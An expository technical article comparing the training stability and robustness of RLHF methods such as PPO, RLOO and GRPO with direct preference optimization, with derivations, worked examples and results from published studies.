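# Stability and robustness of RLHF compared with DPO in aligning language models to human values

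## How RLHF and DPO learn from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods of training a language model on people's choices between answers. Developers apply them late in training, to a model that already writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the choices. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers and is trained towards those the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the recorded choices with a single loss function, much like training a classifier, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers.

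Both methods assume the same model of human choice and, in theory, have the same optimum. Researchers disagree about which trains more stably in practice and which produces the better model when the data, labels or starting model are poor.

RLHF is the older method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. In some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one, and the comparisons were just as useful for training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Direct Preference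 Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, using algebra to remove the reinforcement learning step.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. A *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$.

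Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate these answers by raising the probability it assigns to each of their tokens. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for further training. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of it, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy moves in later stages.

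The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ (for "wins") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loses"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests apologizing and proposing a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying they were busy and letting the professor deal with it. To save labelers' time, Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair records which answer the labeler preferred, but not how strongly.

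### The Bradley-Terry model

Both methods turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through hidden strengths: if two items have strengths $p_1$ and $p_2$, a judge prefers the first with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, gives the form that RLHF and DPO use:

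$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. Because only the difference between rewards matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

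The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that one reward function lies behind all the choices and that chance accounts for the rest. Disagreement between people violates this assumption because it is not chance. The fit is imperfect even for a single careful judge. Under the model, mistakes become extremely rare as the gap in quality grows, but people still slip at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Lambert's textbook calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

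Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide gap adds almost nothing to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly adds roughly the size of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the supervised model by replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. Even this stage needed care. When they shuffled all the pairs together, one pass through the data was enough to overfit, because the pairs from one ranking overlap so heavily. Processing each ranking as a unit solved the problem.

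### The objective that both methods share

A developer who simply maximized the learned reward would get bad text, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. RLHF therefore maximizes the expected reward minus a charge for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

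The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favors answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, to preserve some variety in its answers and, in their story-writing tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic while the labelers judged only its style.

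This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues already used in 2019. Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty fold into one logarithm, and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy, with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

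A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the first has a reward 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the first answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, from 0.2 to about 1.48, while the second's stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the first answer has a probability of about 0.65. At β = 0.2, the factor is only $e^{1}\approx 2.72$ and the first answer's probability rises to about 0.40, so the policy still gives the worse answer more often. A larger β therefore means that a larger difference in reward is needed to outweigh the reference model's probabilities.

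The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so in principle halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In practice, β is small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a fixed β of 0.05 for its reinforcement learning runs, lowered to 0.0325 with the largest reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model can safely guide the policy further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default for DPO.

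### How PPO approaches the optimum

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approaches $\pi^*$ in small steps, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

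1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for departure: β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's. InstructGPT's version charged this token by token.
4. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. The difference between what the answer earned and what the value model predicted is the *advantage*.
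5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It clips the step: once a token's probability has moved by more than, say, 20% in the favorable direction, there is nothing to gain from moving it further.

The new policy then writes fresh answers, and the cycle repeats.

PPO thus limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how far one update moves the policy from the version just before it, while the KL penalty limits how far the whole run moves it from the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) explains that the KL penalty acts through the reward, before the advantage estimate, while clipping acts on the final loss. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result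 scores 1. With clipping at 20%, the average was 0.82. With no limit on the step, it was −0.39, mainly because training failed badly on one task. These numbers come from small networks controlling robots and do not carry over to language models, but oversized steps are a danger for language models too.

Standard RLHF with PPO is resource-intensive because it uses four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Newer algorithms such as RLOO and GRPO, which Zeng and colleagues describe alongside PPO, drop the value model and compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

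### Deriving DPO from the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues ran the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward function therefore corresponds to an optimal policy from which one can read the reward off, apart from the term with $Z(x)$. That term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term that nobody could compute cancels. If $h^*(y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which the optimal policy changes an answer's probability, then

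$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log h^*(y_w)-\beta\log h^*(y_l)\big).$$

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters θ, in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the observed choices exactly as one would fit a reward model. With $h_\theta(y)$ as the same factor for the trainable policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log h_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

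The policy's *implicit reward* is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint on the policy enters the DPO loss through the reference model inside the logarithms. The loss contains no explicit penalty for departing from that model.

The two-answer example illustrates this correspondence. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A policy that gives them 0.65 and 0.35 has implicit rewards of about 0.12 and −0.08 at β = 0.1. These differ by 0.2, the same reward difference the example started with. Under Bradley-Terry, people with this reward difference choose the first answer about 55% of the time. If the data contain the two choices in that proportion, this policy minimizes DPO's loss.

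The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. At the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a weight of one half. The weight rises towards 1 for a pair in the wrong order and falls towards 0 for a pair already well separated, dropping below 0.05 at a reward gap of 3 in the right direction. Without the weight, every pair would keep affecting training at full strength however well the model had learned it, and Rafailov and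 colleagues found that removing it could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under certain conditions. Zeng and colleagues point out that the closed form solves the problem when the search covers all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes DPO as moving directly toward the solution implied by the dataset and β, whereas reinforcement learning updates the policy using newly sampled answers and applies a KL penalty to each.

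### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning that it trains on preference pairs collected beforehand and the policy generates no answers during training. PPO is *online* because it trains on answers the current policy has just generated. This is true even if all the human labels were collected before training, because the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

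A separate choice is whether to keep collecting human labels as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one that they retrained repeatedly on newly labeled outputs from the changing policy. Labelers mostly preferred the summaries produced with the retrained reward model, but retraining made no difference on simpler style tasks. Collecting labels continuously also made training hard to debug, and bad labeling could go unnoticed until a run had ended. As a compromise, they recommended collecting labels in batches, with a complete round of training between batches.

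DPO can follow either pattern. In *iterative DPO*, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a person or a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The next round starts from the resulting model. *Online DPO* shortens each round to a single batch, so every update uses answers from the current policy. Both terms are used loosely, and implementations differ on whether the reference model changes between rounds. If a reward model picks the answers, the method again includes the component that DPO was designed to remove, and it differs from PPO mainly in its loss function. Lambert therefore presents DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers within a longer cycle of feedback and training.

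### Instability, brittleness and how to measure them

Claims that one method is "more robust" often mix two properties. *Training instability* means that a training run diverges, collapses into degenerate text, or ends somewhere quite different after a small change of settings. *Brittleness* means that the finished model's quality depends heavily on the particular data, reference model or test conditions. Schulman and colleagues call an algorithm "robust" if it works on many problems without retuning, which is closer to stability in the sense used here.

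Researchers can measure instability by repeating a run with other random seeds and settings and comparing the spread in reward, KL divergence and final quality. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended quite different distances from the reference model, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the distance at a target. Repeating runs is expensive when people judge the results. The same team left error bars off one of their main charts because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. Comparing one DPO model with one PPO model also gives no estimate of that variance, however many people judge the answers.

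To test for brittleness, researchers keep the trained model fixed and change the test. The usual score is the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer the model's answer to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues computed it at several sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. They also took models trained to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In a task with a known reward, they plotted reward against KL divergence to compare the methods at the same distance from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues changed the judges instead. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

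All of these measures depend on comparison labels, which are a proxy for human values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and their choices depended on their instructions, which put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a labeler in a hurry could check for copied sentences instead of judging the summary. Training on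 the same comparisons with DPO would also have rewarded copying.

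## The case that DPO is more stable to train

DPO's advocates argue that most problems in RLHF training arise in the reinforcement learning stage, which DPO removes. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and proposes a method that needs no sampling during training and little tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* repeats the claim, crediting DPO with a much simpler implementation and better training stability.

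### What DPO leaves out

DPO needs two models in memory, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. Because the preference pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then keep only the policy in memory.

PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so a bad update produces bad training data for the next one. In offline DPO, the data stay the same whatever the policy does.

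PPO also has more settings than DPO. In a comparison of the two methods by Xu and colleagues (2024), DPO needed a value of β, a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes through the data. PPO needed most of these plus a second learning rate for the value model, a sampling temperature, a limit on which tokens the policy could sample, a cap on reward scores, two parameters for estimating advantages, and a number of updates per batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarization, lists more than 20 small choices in the code that also matter. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, which corrupts both the KL penalty and PPO's clipping.

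Rafailov and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to be unstable. An update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its reward, so it needs a baseline to compare that reward against. If every answer to an easy prompt earns a reward of about 5, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of all of them, including the worst. The optimum doesn't change, but the updates become very noisy. PPO gets its baseline from the value model, another large network that has to be trained during the run. In DPO the corresponding term is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels out of the loss.

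### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. An existing sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. They ran PPO at several KL targets and DPO at values of β from 0.05 to 5, checking the policies every 100 steps. DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model.

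In this test, DPO still did better when PPO was trained on the classifier's true scores instead of the learned reward model. This suggests that the optimizer was responsible for PPO's weaker result, at least for this implementation on this small task. Without that comparison, PPO might have lost simply because its reward was poor, since the learned reward model started from GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters.

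The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's, which could drop to the level of the untrained base model. Human judges also favored DPO, preferring its summaries at temperature 0.25 to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of comparisons. They preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to PPO's at temperature 0 in only 17%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0, against 26% for PPO. The team had done little to tune β.

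The third task was single-turn dialogue on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers in the dataset, and it roughly matched a procedure that requires much more computation, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. This test provides little evidence about PPO, though, because the team did not train a PPO model for it. They used a publicly available one and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model.

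These results support the claim that DPO works well with little tuning. They are weaker evidence about instability in the strict sense, because the team varied the settings of PPO and DPO but did not report how much the outcome changed between repeats of the same run. The temperature results concern how brittle a finished model is rather than how stable its training was.

### How PPO breaks

More direct evidence of PPO's fragility comes from a paper that favors PPO, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a plain version of PPO that used batches of 64 answers, then added three techniques one after another. They tested each version on the Anthropic dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with a 34-billion-parameter code model. A reward model not used in training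 graded the dialogue answers. The APPS score is the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Version | Dialogue (reward) | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
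| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Plain PPO cut the introductory APPS score by more than half. A developer who stopped at this result would have concluded that reinforcement learning damages code models. On CodeContest, plain PPO raised the score from 0.9% to 4.3% when the model had 10 attempts per problem but lowered it when the model had 1,000, as one would expect if the policy had narrowed to fewer kinds of solution.

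On dialogue, plain PPO achieved about 94% of the improvement that the fully tuned version did. So the fragility depended on the task, and dialogue was the only one of these tasks that trained on human preferences. The programming runs used a reward of 10 if the program passed every test case and 0 otherwise. The ablation is therefore good evidence that PPO can fail badly when someone sets it up carelessly, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary RLHF. It also gives only one figure per setting, with no spread across seeds, so differences of a few thousandths on dialogue may be noise.

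The all-or-nothing reward may explain why the first two techniques made such a difference on code. Advantage normalization subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Early in a run, the value model predicts badly. Suppose the reward is 10 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails, and the value model predicts 3 for every program when only 5% pass. Failures then have an advantage of −3 and successes +7, the average is −2.5, and training pushes down the probability of nearly everything the model writes. Subtracting the average removes that common push. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the updates steady. The standard deviation is about 2.2 when 5% of programs pass and 5 when half do, so unnormalized updates would more than double in size as the model improved.

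Larger batches help because successes on hard problems are rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no success 53% of the time, and the model learns nothing about what works. With 512 programs, the default in Xu and colleagues' final setup, that happens less than 1% of the time. In dialogue, by contrast, a learned reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch contains useful comparisons. In a separate test on a 13-billion-parameter code model, larger batches improved results at all three levels of difficulty.

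The third technique replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters. Xu and colleagues reason that the policy changes quickly and that a fixed reference would hold it too close to the supervised model, which hurts performance on hard tasks. However, the KL penalty then no longer measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, so it offers less protection against a flawed reward. This hardly matters when the reward comes from test cases, but it could matter with a learned reward model.

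### Whether PPO's machinery is needed

None of this shows that reinforcement learning has to be fragile. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that language models mostly don't have the problem PPO's safeguards address. Those safeguards suit networks that start from random weights, where one oversized update can ruin the policy. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step.

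They tested this by changing individual parts of PPO. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm. They also varied how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions rather than on the reward the answer actually received. The more the advantage relied on the predictions, the lower the final reward was.

In their alternative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the policy writes $k$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

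$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other three. The last answer then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, and the first has an advantage of 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. This method doesn't need a network to learn the baseline, and it treats the whole answer as a single action.

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four answers per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, while PPO won 67.6% and DPO won 66.6%. On the Anthropic dialogue data with a Llama model, RLOO won 64.1%, PPO 32.0% and DPO 61.9%. RLOO beat DPO in all three pairings of model and dataset, by 2 to 11 points.

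PPO's score on dialogue looks suspiciously low. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO. Xu and colleagues trained PPO on the same dataset with a model of similar size, and it outperformed DPO. The two teams used different base models and tests, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, the claim that PPO is hard to get right gains some support when competent researchers run it on the same data and get such different results.

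In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert attributes the spread of such methods to their simplicity and lower memory use. He also warns that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Collapse in larger models

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-known of the simpler methods. Like RLOO, it compares answers to the same prompt, but it divides the result by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. It became popular for training models to reason, and large-scale use exposed new faults.

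To save time, developers usually sample one large batch of answers and make several updates from it. By the second update the policy has changed, and the answers come from a slightly outdated version of it. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token with the ratio

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the answer and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that such weights only work when averaged over many samples from the same distribution, and GRPO has a single token at each position. What it adds, on their account, is noise that builds up over long answers. They report collapses that they could not undo, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning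 the settings.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In one 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the same answer activated, and the token ratios swung wildly. The team's earlier remedy was *routing replay*, which records the experts used under the old policy and forces the new one to reuse them. Their new method, GSPO, instead computes one ratio for the whole answer:

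$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. It then clips whole answers. GSPO trained the same model steadily without routing replay, and learned faster than GRPO even though it discarded roughly a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports a different problem with clipping. Rare tokens tended to get high ratios after the first update, so clipping removed them from all later updates on that batch. MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the weight of these tokens but still lets the model learn from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

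These repairs conflict. In December 2025 the Alibaba team returned to token-level weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that a token-level objective approximates the whole-answer one well as long as the model that writes the answers and the model being updated stay very close. The approximation replaces a product of ratios with a sum. If each ratio is 1.0001, then over 1,000 tokens the product is 1.105 and the sum gives 1.100. If each ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the sum gives 2.00. Small discrepancies therefore matter much more in long answers.

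Their experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, a very basic algorithm was the most stable. With two or four updates, training collapsed early unless they used both clipping and routing replay. With eight, only one form of routing replay kept training stable. They treat the need for clipping as evidence against CISPO, which never drops a token. But they tested their own algorithm without clipping, not CISPO itself, and MiniMax kept an adapted CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

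### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The instability that has drawn the most attention since 2025 arises because developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the same model gives the same token slightly different probabilities in each. This instability has little to do with the choice of loss function.

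*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch with VeXact, a sampling program that matches the training program bit for bit. In one experiment, two runs on a 30-billion-parameter model differed only in the sampling program. With a standard sampling program, performance began to fall after step 280, and the score on held-out competition mathematics dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score rose to 0.534.

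In the same paper's test of GRPO on a small model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With the standard program and GRPO's usual ratio calculation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. Clipping did not prevent this. The usual KL estimates, which developers watch for signs of trouble, stayed almost flat while the reward was already falling.

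*Truncated importance sampling* is the common correction for the mismatch between the training and sampling programs. It weights each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampling program, and caps the weight so that no single token dominates. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the mismatch large by sampling at lower numerical precision, and training collapsed quickly when they left out the correction.

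Studies disagree on whether the correction is enough. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces many collapses to one or a few tokens whose probability was above 0.4 in one program and as low as 0.01 in the other. Truncated importance sampling delayed these collapses by only a few steps, but strictly filtering the affected samples worked. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that long runs can still collapse with such corrections because the mismatch changes during training, and it proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. In the VeXact experiments, however, one combination of existing corrections came close to matching the run with no mismatch.

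Most of this evidence comes from training on mathematics problems with checkable answers and no learned reward model, so a bad reward model cannot explain the collapses. RLHF runs that use the same software have the same weakness, though its effect is probably smaller when answers are short. Offline DPO avoids the problem because the training program computes every probability in its loss. It can still fail in other ways, since results depend on β and training can make the preferred answers less likely.

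### Current recipes

Developers now often use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. This last stage mainly uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. It builds on GRPO and includes truncated importance sampling.

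This order makes practical sense because DPO uses existing preference pairs and takes little compute, while the more fragile and compute-heavy reinforcement learning stage is used where a checker can grade any new answer the model produces. It is less clear how much the earlier stages matter after a long reinforcement learning run. Zheng and colleagues started a stable recipe from three models, each fine-tuned on answers from a different stronger model, and all three ended at about the same level in mathematics. They did not test a DPO stage, and mathematics scores don't measure tone, tact or harmlessness, which no program can check.

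## The case that RLHF is more robust

Researchers who favor RLHF mostly accept that DPO is easier to train, but they argue that the finished model is less robust because DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset and can go wrong on answers that the dataset lacks. RLHF has a separate reward model that can score any answer, and its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy itself generates. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as trading robustness for simplicity.

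### Answers outside the data

Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, in which the labeler preferred the first answer to the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

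which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$. The third answer's probability does not appear in it. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore fits the data as well as one that always gives the first. PPO's objective excludes that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, both DPO and a learned reward model overrated some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept these answers improbable even though it used the faulty reward model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

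The three-answer example overstates that protection. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is finite. Suppose the reference model gave the third answer a probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally between the other two. At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy would make the third answer as likely as the first if the reward model scored it just 0.62 higher. The penalty works only while the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers stay small relative to β. The example also shows only that DPO's loss permits a bad policy, which training may never reach.

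### Separate and implicit rewards

Much therefore depends on whether a separate reward model judges unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on one preference dataset and tested them on five others, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. The margin on the other datasets was small, though, with the implicit reward losing 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

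Even a small margin can affect the final model. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to choose the pairs for two rounds of iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. After ordinary DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

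*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how each reward is computed. A separate reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole answer, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

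They tested this on six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models did better than implicit rewards when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the test moved from general instructions to mathematics and code. These results are compatible with the study by Lin and colleagues, who had not tested code or reasoning.

Razin and colleagues also reject a common explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must be able to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the model with the implicit reward could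 not write any valid routes.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) estimated how much a separate reward model improves the final policy. They labeled Anthropic's dialogue data with a strong reward model that stood in for the true preferences, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model using several methods. They scored each method by averaging its win rates against the supervised model and the dataset's preferred answers. Offline DPO scored 63.3%, while iterative DPO, which used a separate reward model trained on the same pairs, scored 72.7%.

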